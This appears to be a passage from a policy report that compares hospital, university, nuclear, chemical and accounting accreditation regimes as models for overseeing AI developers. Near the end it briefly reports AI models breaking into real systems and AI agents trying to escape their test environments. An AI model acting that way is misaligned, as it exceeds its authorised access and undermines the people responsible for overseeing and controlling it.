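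Because the study was observational, it cannot show whether accreditation affected these results. Hospitals chose their route, and those that chose state inspection tended to be smaller and more rural. If accredited hospitals already had better equipment, accreditation may look more beneficial than it was. If they took more complicated cases than the records show, it may look less beneficial. The main limitation is that every hospital in the study was under some form of inspection, so the results provide little evidence about what would happen without any. They give no sign, however, that paying a private accreditor serves patients much better than state inspection.

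Earlier and later studies don't settle the question. Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011), in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures*, reported that hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission scored better than unaccredited ones on recommended treatments in 2004 and improved more by 2008. Four of the five researchers worked for the Joint Commission. A wider review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021), found 24 studies of patient outcomes worldwide, of which 15 reported benefits and five reported none. Counting studies this way gives weak ones the same weight as strong ones, and researchers may be less likely to publish a study that finds no effect.

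The newer studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* (2020), a South Korean study, compared the same hospitals before and after accreditation and found that, after accreditation, fewer heart-attack and stroke patients died within 30 days. But treatment for both conditions has been improving generally, and in a before-and-after comparison that improvement can look like an effect of accreditation. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* (2021) found slightly fewer deaths from heart attacks at accredited hospitals, but their readmissions and length of stay were no better.

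*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) used unaccredited hospitals as a control group, which guards better against such trends. It found no significant overall gains in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, and a possible rise in hospital deaths. The researchers considered whether accredited hospitals had begun to attract sicker patients, but deaths from heart attacks, which are severe whichever hospital treats them, also rose.

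After a century of hospital accreditation, its benefit is still uncertain, even though researchers can study thousands of hospitals and the recorded deaths of millions of patients. Outcome data from a handful of AI developers would provide much weaker evidence of whether accreditation works.

### Kept out, or brought in

For 47 years, the American College of Surgeons and then the Joint Commission inspected hospitals without federal backing. Their work may have delayed a federal inspectorate by making one seem unnecessary. But when Medicare made public money depend on hospitals' safety, Congress adopted the private scheme because it already existed. University accreditors came to control access to federal money in a similar way.

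The Commission gained a great deal from this, because it kept its hospitals, fees and inspectors, and for years the law protected it from higher federal standards. In return it has gradually lost much of its freedom as a private body. CMS now describes accreditation as an "inherently governmental function" that private organisations perform. From 2027 accreditors must adopt the wording of Medicare's own conditions as their minimum standards, put their inspectors through CMS's basic online training, and withdraw accreditation from any facility that Medicare expels, which they have not always done. Accreditors can still set higher standards. Some commenters on the rule argued that Congress never authorised CMS to regulate accreditors' business practices, but CMS disagreed.

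So the Commission became part of state intervention, but the government also depends on the Commission, because it has no other inspectorate large enough to replace it. Congress made this dependence worse by giving the Commission's approval full legal effect in 1965 and working out how to supervise and remove the Commission only later, when most hospitals already relied on it. California has done the reverse, creating a power to remove AI auditors before their work carries much legal weight. If legislators later make audits compulsory, or treat an approval as proof of compliance, they will still be able to dismiss an auditor, provided that no single one has by then acquired the Joint Commission's share of the market.

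## Universities: accreditation by mission and federal recognition

University accreditors, like the Joint Commission, began as private associations and came to control access to federal money. Medicare sets its own conditions for hospitals, but Congress has forbidden federal officials to write academic standards for colleges. The officials instead decide which accreditors to recognise, and leave the accreditors to define what makes a good college.

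### Judging a college by its own aims

American colleges began forming regional associations in 1885, mainly to agree on what students should know before entering college and which institutions taught at college level. The North Central Association, which covered the Midwest, published its first list of accredited colleges in 1913. Its requirements included a minimum endowment and a minimum number of departments. Critics complained that these minimums forced very different colleges to follow one model, and in 1934 the Association began judging each college by its own stated purposes.

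Most accreditors now follow similar steps, according to GAO's *Higher Education* (2014), a study by the Government Accountability Office:

1. The college writes a self-study that compares its performance with the accreditor's standards.
2. Volunteers, generally from other member colleges, read the self-study and visit the campus.
3. The visitors write a confidential report and recommend a decision.
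4. The accreditor's board, which includes representatives of member colleges and of the public, makes the decision. The college can appeal.

Approval lasts up to ten years. For example, the New England Commission of Higher Education (NECHE) renewed the Lebanese American University's accreditation after a visit in autumn 2025 and asked the university to keep diversifying its income. NECHE will carry out a focused evaluation in 2027, expects a written report in 2029 and will hold the next full review in 2034, according to Zawya's *Continued NECHE Accreditation affirms LAU’s Institutional Strength*. This is the university's own press release, and outsiders can't compare it with the report from the visit.

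A college that falls short of its accreditor's standards usually gets time to improve. The accreditor can issue a warning, put the college on probation, or order it to show why it should keep its accreditation. As a last resort, the accreditor can terminate the accreditation.

Universities accepted this method because it left them in charge of their own goals. A music conservatory did not need laboratories, and a community college was not marked down for publishing little research. The reviewers were professors and administrators who could expect a similar visit themselves, which gave them reason to be both fair and lenient.

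Relying on accreditors also let Congress pay for students' education without the government judging what universities taught. Otherwise, federal officials would have had to assess whether courses in subjects such as history or biology were good enough for a college to receive public money.

### How accreditors came to control student aid

The GI Bill of 1944 paid tuition for veterans of the Second World War, and many new trade schools opened to collect the money while teaching very little. When Congress passed a similar law for Korean War veterans in 1952, it told the US Commissioner of Education to publish a list of accreditors that he considered reliable judges of quality. State agencies could then rely on a listed accreditor's approval when approving courses for veterans.

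The Higher Education Act of 1965 relied on the same list when it created federal grants and loans for students in general. Accreditors did not have to change their methods, but a university that lost their approval now lost federal money. By fiscal year 2013, the Department of Education was spending more than $136 billion a year on student aid.

Congress tightened the system after a Senate inquiry into abuses of student aid. *Quality Assurance Initiative Putting Taxpayers and Students First*, by the legal advocacy group Student Defense, describes how a 1992 law strengthened accreditors' role as gatekeepers and put more weight on student outcomes. The law now names ten areas in which a recognised accreditor must have standards, including student achievement, curricula, faculty and finances, but it prohibits the Department from prescribing what those standards contain. In 2008, after the Department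 tried to push accreditors towards measurable results, Congress also barred it from setting criteria for student achievement. Colleges may still set their own achievement standards to suit their missions.

An accreditor that wants federal recognition sends the Department of Education evidence that it meets the legal criteria. Staff examine its standards and procedures and visit the accreditor. An 18-member advisory committee then discusses the case in public and makes its own recommendation. The House, the Senate and the Department each appoint six of the committee's members. A senior Department official decides, and the accreditor can appeal to the secretary of education. Recognition lasts for up to five years.

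### Recognition without the state

The Council for Higher Education Accreditation (CHEA), a private association of colleges founded in 1996, also reviews accreditors and recognises those that meet its standards. Its recognition does not make colleges eligible for federal aid, so accreditors that seek it do so for their reputation.

ABET, which accredits engineering programmes, is recognised by the Council but not by the Department. It does not need the Department's recognition, because engineering students can get federal aid if another accreditor has approved their university as a whole. This is good evidence that private recognition can work where the people using it know the field. But some of the demand for ABET's approval comes from state boards, many of which look for an ABET-accredited degree when they license engineers.

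Private recognition has also been less durable than federal recognition. CHEA's predecessor dissolved in 1993 after disputes among its members, whereas the government has kept its list of recognised accreditors since the 1950s. Colleges fund both CHEA and the accreditors, so both depend on the institutions being accredited. The same would be true of AI auditing if frontier developers paid both their auditors and the standards body that certified those auditors.

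### How rarely accreditors withdrew approval

Between October 2009 and March 2014, accreditors issued at least 984 sanctions to 621 schools. They put 328 schools on probation and terminated the accreditation of 66. Accreditors had about 6,850 member schools, so they terminated roughly one in every 470 each year.

A low sanction rate could mean that most schools were good. Accreditors told GAO that they turned away weak applicants and often worked with struggling schools instead of punishing them. But some accreditors sanctioned none of their members while one sanctioned 41 per cent, and differences in school quality are unlikely to explain all of that variation. Accreditors also had reason to hesitate, since termination cuts off federal aid and can close a school. One representative said that policymakers think accreditors terminate too seldom, while people living near a terminated college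 think they are too harsh.

GAO then tested whether schools with weak student outcomes were more likely to be sanctioned. It combined measures such as graduation, dropout and loan default rates, and compared the schools with the weakest and strongest outcomes. Overall, schools with weaker outcomes were no more likely to face probation or termination. Schools with weak finances were more likely to be sanctioned, probably because finances are easier to judge than teaching quality.

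The average hides a difference between two kinds of accreditor.

| | Regional accreditors | National accreditors |
|---|---|---|
| **Member schools** | 3,134 | 3,719 |
| **Mostly accredited** | Public and non-profit colleges | For-profit schools (83 per cent) |
| **Usual test of academic quality** | Standards the school sets for itself | Often numerical benchmarks set by the accreditor |
| **More likely to punish schools with weak student outcomes?** | Yes | No |
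| **More likely to punish schools with weak finances?** | Yes | Yes |

Accreditors that relied on a school's own mission were better at punishing schools with weak results than those that set numerical targets. This is evidence against the claim that mission-based review is always lenient, but it doesn't prove that the method caused the difference. The two groups accredited very different schools, and national accreditors often looked at data the Department did not collect, such as job placement rates. Federal graduation rates also left out part-time and returning students. For private colleges under regional accreditors, the result was statistically significant only at a looser threshold than GAO's other findings.

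The Department made little use of what accreditors told it. GAO found no sign that it had followed up on 36 of 93 schools that accreditors had put on probation in fiscal year 2012. One official said her team never responded to probations because there were too many, although fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 schools receiving aid had been on probation that year.

Recognition reviews were weak because accreditors chose most of the evidence. Department officials admitted that an accreditor could easily hide problematic documents. GAO reported that by August 2023 the Department was using its own database to pick schools whose files an accreditor had to produce. Any agency that designates AI auditors could immediately do the same by choosing which past audits to read.

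In 2015 the Department also asked Congress to repeal the ban on setting expectations for student achievement, but Congress left the ban in place. A later GAO report described proposals for new bodies to set academic standards, which would have given accreditors less say over those standards.

### ACICS

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), a national accreditor, had approved campuses of two large for-profit chains, Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute. Corinthian closed in 2015 and ITT in 2016, after federal investigators found that they had misled students. Democrats in Congress asked why ACICS had kept approving them.

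The Department withdrew ACICS's recognition in 2016, near the end of the Obama administration. In March 2018 a federal judge ruled that officials had failed to consider evidence ACICS had submitted, and sent the case back to the Department. Betsy DeVos, the education secretary under Trump, restored recognition later that year. In 2020 USA Today reported that ACICS had accredited a university in South Dakota that appeared to have no students or teachers.

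The Department terminated ACICS's recognition again in 2021, after its staff and the advisory committee recommended it. ACICS appealed, and Deputy Secretary Cindy Marten made the termination final in August 2022. According to Inside Higher Ed's *Education Department terminates ACICS in final decision* (2022), ACICS called the process "riddled with procedural defects and tainted by prejudicial politicization". Under Secretary James Kvaal said the decision was based on years of failure to meet minimum standards, not on the accreditor's reputation.

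This case supports both sides of the argument over government recognition. The government eventually withdrew recognition from a bad accreditor. But ACICS had federal recognition when it approved Corinthian and ITT, so the official list reassured students who had reason to be wary. Withdrawing recognition took almost six years and two attempts, and the result changed with the party in power. Part of that delay was avoidable, because the first attempt failed in court on procedure.

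By 2022 only 27 colleges still relied on ACICS, down from more than 200 in 2016. The Department gave them 18 months to find another accreditor and barred them from enrolling new students who could not finish within that time. Any law requiring AI audits would need a similar arrangement for the clients of an auditor that loses its licence.

### The administration's case for change

ACICS accredited schools that failed their students. Trump's complaint was also about what accreditors demanded of good universities, and he turned it into a campaign promise in 2023. He called accreditation his "secret weapon" for reclaiming universities from "the radical left", according to WVPE's *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges* (2026).

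President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025, *Reforming Accreditation To Strengthen Higher Education* (Federal Register, 2025), criticised accreditors mainly for poor student results and for requiring colleges to pursue diversity in ways the administration considered illegal discrimination. It reported that only 64 per cent of undergraduates finished within six years, and that almost a quarter of bachelor's degrees and more than 40 per cent of master's degrees left graduates financially worse off. The order named the accreditors of law and medical schools, and told the education secretary to suspend or terminate recognition where accreditors broke the law.

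GAO's findings a decade earlier support the first reason. Kyle Beltramini of the American Council of Trustees and Alumni, which backs the changes, argues in *Department of Education Releases New Accreditation Regulations* (2026) that accreditation has been a "closed loop" for decades. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the order's instructions. The order objects to accreditors attaching ideological conditions to student aid, but it also directs the secretary to ensure that accreditation requires colleges to prioritise "intellectual diversity amongst faculty".

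### The 2026 rule

A committee of negotiators from higher education agreed on a draft rule in May 2026. NAICU's *Significant Changes Would Reshape Accreditation*, from an association of private colleges, called it a substantial improvement on the Department's first proposal. The Department published the draft in August and received about 7,000 responses in a month. It issued the final rule on 30 October, without substantive changes, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*. The rule takes effect on 1 July 2027. Congress did not ask for it, and questions remain about whether parts of it exceed the secretary's authority, as Duane Morris' *Competition, Quality And Control* (2026) points out. Its main provisions, as that law firm describes them, are these:

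- A new accreditor can apply for recognition once it has standards, procedures and at least one applicant. Until now it needed two years of accrediting activity first.
- A college can change accreditors without waiting for the Department's approval. The Department will accept its reasons unless, for example, the college is trying to escape enforcement.
- Accreditors must examine results for individual programmes, including completion, employment and earnings compared with cost, but they choose the pass marks.
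- Accreditors' own decisions must be neutral towards viewpoint and ideology.
- An accreditor with links to a trade association must set its own budget and keep separate staff and, from July 2028, separate offices. The association may not choose the accreditor's decision-makers.

In *How Will Trump's New Rule Change Programmatic Accreditation?*, Blake (2026) reported that policy experts largely agree that trade groups have too much influence over some accreditors, and that this influence makes degrees longer and more expensive. They disagree on whether the rule will help. A similar test for AI would deny recognition to an audit body whose directors were picked by the developers' own association.

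Making it easier for colleges to switch accreditors is riskier, because a college may do as Countrywide did and look for a more lenient overseer. The Department can refuse a switch meant to avoid oversight, but it would have to work out the college's motive. It is not allowed to assign colleges to accreditors, which is the remedy California's advisers suggested for AI auditors.

The dispute over intellectual diversity is about how much power the rule gives officials. Accreditors must consider a college's policies on academic freedom and on encouraging a range of views among its staff. The Department told critics that it had not forced accreditors to adopt any particular standard and would not penalise an accreditor merely for having no formal policy on the subject. A spokesperson said the rule gives the Department no "authority to police speech", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's 'Secret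 Weapon' Against Colleges Goes Live in July* (2026).

Nasser Paydar, CHEA's president, said that parts of the rule prescribe how independent accreditors must do their work. His colleague Antoinette Flores said some accreditors were "kind of guessing in the dark" about what the Department expected. Bob Shireman, a former Obama administration official, told NPR that the government could now tell colleges, through their accreditors, what balance of opinion to have.

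The wording supports the Department's position more than Shireman's. But it is vague, and the officials who will interpret it also decide whether each accreditor keeps its recognition. A cautious accreditor may therefore demand more of colleges than the rule does, and possibly more than a strict rule would.

### Recognition as a means of pressure

Officials had already begun to use accreditors to put pressure on universities. In June 2025 the Department told Columbia University's accreditor that civil rights investigators had found the university in breach of anti-discrimination law. Later that month the accreditor warned Columbia that its accreditation might be in jeopardy, but did not withdraw it. According to Moody (2026), in *Accreditation Panel Recommends Suspending APA, Punts on ABA*, the advisory committee voted in September 2026 to recommend suspending the American Psychological Association's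 accrediting body over an alleged failure to address antisemitism, and deadlocked on the law schools' accreditor. The Department makes the decision.

The Department can also use the same powers for ordinary supervision. On 21 October it found that three large accreditors of career schools had failed to meet 21, 17 and 10 of the criteria for recognition. It barred the two with the worst records from taking on new schools for 12 months and told all three to correct their faults by October 2027, according to Duane Morris' *Department Of Education Tightens Oversight Of Three Large Accrediting Agencies* (2026). Schools that the three already accredited kept their accreditation and access to student aid. A state could likewise bar a lax AI auditor from taking new clients.

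The power to license AI auditors would carry the same political risk. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. If the federal government licensed auditors, as the Great American AI Act draft proposes, a later administration could press them to check developers for ideological neutrality too. Legislators could reduce the risk by listing the grounds for removing an auditor and limiting them to honesty, independence and competence. California's SB 813 comes close, but it only requires the agency to consider the listed grounds and does not state that the list is complete.

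### Accreditors backed by states

Florida's leaders had wanted a different accreditor long before Trump's order. Rainwater (2026), in *SACSCOC Draft Principles Reveal CPHE is Not the Only Threat*, traces the idea to a 2011 talk by the president of Florida State University, who was responding to proposals from a conservative think tank in Texas. Florida later passed a law requiring its public colleges to change accreditors, and in June 2025 its university system and five other systems, all in Republican-leaning southern states, founded the Commission for Public Higher Education. Two of the founders had publicly disagreed with their accreditor over conflicts of interest and how managers and professors share power.

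Florida contributed $4 million to the Commission, and the Trump administration has also given it money. Cameron Howell, an adviser to the Commission, defends it with the usual case for mission-based review. He argues that public universities have similar missions, finances and governance, so an accreditor that specialises in them should judge them better than one that covers a region. Isaac Kamola of the American Association of University Professors sees a conflict of interest, because the states that run the universities would also control their accreditor. Both arguments appear in Higher Ed Dive's *State lawmakers eye accreditation policy changes as new agency forms*.

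Older accreditors also have members' representatives on their boards, so the conflict isn't new. But a regional accreditor has hundreds of member colleges, and no single owner dominates it. The six founding systems nominated six of the Commission's eight directors, and those six elected the other two. *Aspiring Accreditor Approves First Institution* (Blake, 2026) reported that the Commission's first approval, in October 2026, went to Florida Polytechnic University, which belongs to one of the founding systems.

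That approval does not yet count for federal aid. The Commission's first ten colleges must keep another accreditor until the Department recognises the new one, so outsiders can compare two accreditors' verdicts on the same college. The Commission had planned to apply for recognition in late 2027, but the new rule lets it apply sooner. Once it is recognised, its members can drop the other accreditor, which will end the comparison.

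## Nuclear power and chemicals: industry oversight under threat of regulation

Governments gave hospital and university accreditors their power by tying public money to their approval. American nuclear and chemical companies built private oversight because, in each industry, a disaster at one company's plant made the others fear that the public and the government would punish them all. Nuclear utilities created a private inspectorate, and its admirers credit it with much of the industry's improvement in safety. Chemical companies adopted a code of conduct with almost no enforcement, and researchers found that members cut their pollution no faster than companies outside the scheme.

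### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

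INPO sends inspectors to every American nuclear plant about once every two years. The teams include staff from other utilities, and they spend around two weeks watching operators work, checking records and questioning managers. Utilities help develop the standards, but INPO decides their content, according to slides from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The standards are meant to exceed legal requirements.

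INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. It keeps the ratings from the public, but chief executives learn at a closed annual conference how their plants compare. All of them attend, according to the slides. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety regulator, withhold reports that INPO had given it in confidence.

Utilities insure their plants through a mutual company that they own, and INPO's ratings affect their premiums. A commenter on Devanney's nuclear power blog claims that a plant without INPO's approval would lose its insurance altogether, but could not find the book the claim came from. If so, the threat is severe, because federal rules require reactor owners to carry insurance.

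### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric, was a test of INPO's influence over a badly managed company. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the case in a private letter to a committee of the company's board. Austin, writing for the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of decline at the plant in December 1984 and warned the chief executive. A year later they gave it the lowest rating, and Pate then met privately with the company's two top executives. In October 1986 INPO raised the rating to 4.

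On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) reports that NRC investigators had confirmed this themselves. The company's own inquiry heard that nearly every control-room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some time in the preceding months. One witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

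INPO had recognised bad management more than two years before the shutdown, but it could not make the company change. Its inspectors also failed to discover that operators were sleeping. The NRC was not much quicker to act on the management problems, but unlike INPO it had the power to close the plant. It criticised the problems in a June 1986 report, and its chairman raised them with the chief executive that November.

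INPO had more influence after the shutdown. The company's recovery plan put most of the blame on the plant and its operators. Pate told the board committee that the NRC might well allow a restart on the basis of the plan, but that its improvements were unlikely to last without fundamental changes at head office. A panel of five industry advisers formed by INPO agreed. When the company refused to show INPO its files on the sleeping operators, Pate insisted, and INPO's representative read them within days.

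Pate called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog. The company's chief executive and president both left in 1988. That summer the NRC imposed its largest fine ever on a utility it licensed, as its chairman confirmed in reply to a state official's complaint (NRC, 1988).

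### How much INPO improved safety

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives INPO much of the credit for a transformation in nuclear safety. The utilities were "hostages" because an accident at any plant could threaten them all. Rees also argues that INPO worked because the NRC stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

American reactors ran better after 1979. They produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000, according to federal statistics. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and no commercial reactor in the United States has melted down since Three Mile Island.

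These figures cannot separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. After the accident the NRC tightened its rules and expanded its programme of placing inspectors at the plants. Utilities also gained experience and closed some poor reactors, and in the 1990s new electricity markets rewarded owners who kept their plants running. Researchers would normally compare members with non-members, but every nuclear utility joined INPO at about the same time. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this problem is common in studies of concentrated industries.

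Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, because an owner can raise it by postponing repairs. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin metal lining to contain the pressure. The owner had postponed the inspection that would have revealed the damage, and neither INPO nor the NRC's inspectors at the plant had recognised the danger.

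### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Companies with good records suffered too. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) describes polls by Dow Canada, which found that people had specific opinions about Dow only if they lived within six kilometres of its plants. Industry polls in the United States also found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

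American companies responded through their trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council. In 1989 its members ratified Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes, and the association made participation a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash argues that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts.

The codes covered more than 100 management practices, such as consulting neighbours and preparing for emergencies, but did not set acceptable levels of pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) observes that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association. A board member described the approach as a "velvet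 glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled anyone.

In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 participating plants with nine questions about safety and environmental policies, which the scheme required them to disclose. Only about one plant in ten answered all nine, based on figures in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but the reviewers did not audit companies or identify breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated their calls in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the required information.

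### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using emissions data that federal law required plants to report. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, and so were companies that polluted more than others in the same branch of the industry. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. With controls for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the study. Emissions across the industry fell by almost half. Non-members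 improved faster after 1990, while members continued at about the same rate as before.

King and Lenox concluded that, without penalties, some companies had joined for the reputation and made little extra effort. They acknowledged that members might have reported emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

The comparison could also mislead if the companies that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant under study. For example, if a local rule forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, so Dow is more likely to join, and all its plants join with it. But the rule does not directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Comparing plants whose membership differs for such reasons gives a fairer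 test of membership's effect on pollution.

An early version of their work found no reduction in pollution relative to output at members' plants, and in some models air pollution rose by 7 to 9 per cent. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. The average plant was cutting pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so this was equivalent to almost four years of lost progress. The method assumes that Dow could not use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up in Louisiana more cheaply. That assumption is doubtful, and the estimates vary considerably between versions, but neither version found that the scheme reduced pollution on average.

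*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found, by contrast, that members had fewer workplace accidents. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its staff, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. A voluntary code may help a company do what is already in its interest. Li and colleagues found no such benefit between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other companies had caught up.

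### Outside certification

The association approved compulsory certification by outside auditors in 2002 and required it from 2005, with renewal every three years. Researchers could then see whether the lack of outside checks had been the main weakness.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants before and after third-party certification began in 2005. It found no statistically detectable effect on members' emissions relative to non-members'. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no statistically detectable effect.

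Both studies could have missed a small benefit. Still, certifiers mainly checked that a company had a management system and followed it, so a company could pass with modest targets. An AI auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework would have the same limitation.

The association publishes its own results, but they are hard to interpret. Its 2024 summary reported that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2 per cent since 2017, when fewer plants were reporting (American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024)). The 2025 edition reported a 6 per cent fall. Neither figure comes with a comparison to companies outside the scheme, so the results do not show whether membership helps.

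### Conditions for private oversight

King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, attribute INPO's success to its small membership, limited competition between utilities, and the NRC's power to punish. The nuclear and chemical industries also differ in two other ways that matter: how much one company's failure hurts the others, and whether anyone can see that a company is failing.

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals (Responsible Care before 2005) |
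|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 27, including every operator of a commercial reactor | About 180, with more than 1,000 companies outside |
| **Damage from one company's failure** | All may face new rules and help to pay | Strong after Bhopal, weak for routine pollution |
| **Who looks for faults** | INPO's inspection teams and the NRC | The company itself, then industry peers |
| **Penalties** | Poor ratings, dearer insurance, pressure on the board | Expulsion, which the association did not use |
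| **Regulator** | Could close a plant | Enforced pollution law, not the codes |

#### Few members

Frontier AI meets this condition better than chemicals did, since six companies signed the White House Accord. But the membership of a new industry can change quickly. INPO has had little contact with some companies developing new reactors, many of them very small, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). The government can find a new reactor company because it needs an NRC licence before it can operate, whereas no American law requires a new AI developer to get a licence before it trains a model.

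AI developers also compete much more directly than nuclear utilities did. Most utilities in 1979 sold electricity in their own territory at prices set by state regulators, so they lost little by telling each other about a faulty valve. A developer that describes how its safeguards failed may give a rival useful information about its model or lose customers to that rival.

#### Shared damage

Reactor owners have a direct financial interest in each other's safety. Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every owner must contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million for each reactor it owns. A utility would also gain few customers from an accident at a rival's plant.

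The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill concluded that the oil industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, also depended on its worst performers, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. In chemicals, a later study by Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that an accident at one company lowered the share prices of similar companies, and that this effect weakened after Responsible Care began. If this is right, Responsible Care protected its members from each other's accidents without making them cut pollution faster.

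An AI developer's accident may harm its rivals or help them. Suppose a breach at one company would send $2 billion of business to a competitor, while a government crackdown on the whole industry would cost that competitor $5 billion. The competitor loses on average only if the chance of a crackdown is above 40 per cent. Below that, it gains on average from the breach and has little financial reason to pay for an accreditor that would prevent it.

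After the Hugging Face breach, California sued only OpenAI, and any customers who left could go to Anthropic or Google. But legislators and officials took measures that affected all the large developers, and Anthropic's models turned out to have broken into real systems too. A catastrophe would probably bring a crackdown on every developer, so rivals have the strongest reason to prevent each other's worst accidents, which are also the rarest. Legislators could strengthen that incentive by requiring developers to help pay for each other's disasters, as reactor owners must.

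#### Seeing faults

Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care only because federal law made all large plants report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. King and Lenox noted that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. There is no public count of how often AI agents try to escape their test environments, and the reports California requires cover only the most serious incidents. If a private accreditor claimed success, nobody could check.

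Peach Bottom shows the limits of occasional visits, since operators are unlikely to sleep while inspectors are watching. AI developers can log everything an agent does, so an examiner could also review what happened between visits. This depends on the developer keeping complete logs and handing them over, and Philadelphia Electric at first refused to hand over its files.

#### Real sanctions

Competitors who jointly punish another company can break competition law, which was one reason the chemical association relied on persuasion. King and Lenox report that INPO, by contrast, twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then inspected and in one case ordered a shutdown. They do not name the plants, and Pate's account of Peach Bottom mentions no such referral before the NRC closed the plant.

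SAFA, the standards body that three AI developers are planning, could copy this by promising to tell a public authority when a developer ignores a serious finding. Developers might then be less candid with its auditors. Reporting only faults that a developer had refused to fix would reduce that risk, because an engineer could still admit a problem without triggering a report.

#### A regulator that can act

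The Deepwater Horizon commission considered INPO a possible model for offshore drilling, but only alongside strong public regulation. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report, concluded that the industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, and that this oversight would not be enough on its own. The oil companies set up a safety centre in 2011, but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobbying group. The commission had warned that lobbying compromised the institute's work on safety standards.

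American AI developers face a weaker regulatory threat than nuclear utilities did. No federal agency has the NRC's clear power to order a dangerous system to stop, and California's proposal to give an agency that power still needs legislation. The European Commission can already restrict a model or take it off the EU market. A private accreditor could therefore refer an uncooperative developer to the Commission with more effect than to a US agency, although the Commission's power over pre-release testing is disputed.

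## Company accounts and medical devices: auditors supervised by the state

In company accounts and medical devices, a public authority supervises the private auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, supervised the reactors but mostly not INPO's inspectors. Supervision of American accountants and European device assessors was light until a scandal in each field led legislators to tighten it, so each system can be compared before and after the change.

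### Accountants reviewing accountants

Every company that sells shares to the American public must hire an outside accounting firm to audit its annual accounts. The auditor tests a sample of transactions and estimates, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances. Investors rely on this opinion without seeing the evidence behind it.

Until 2002, other accountants checked the auditors' work. The AICPA, the accountants' institute, began a voluntary programme of peer review in 1977, and its members voted to make it compulsory in 1988, according to Henry's *Peer Review a Pillar of Protecting Public Interest*. Every three years, another firm reviewed each firm's quality controls and a sample of its audit files, then issued a clean, modified or adverse opinion. A firm could choose its own reviewer, and the largest firms reviewed each other. The private panel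 that oversaw the programme depended on the profession for money. In 2000 the panel wanted to check whether the big firms were obeying the rules on independence from clients, but the AICPA's section for auditors of listed companies refused to pay for it.

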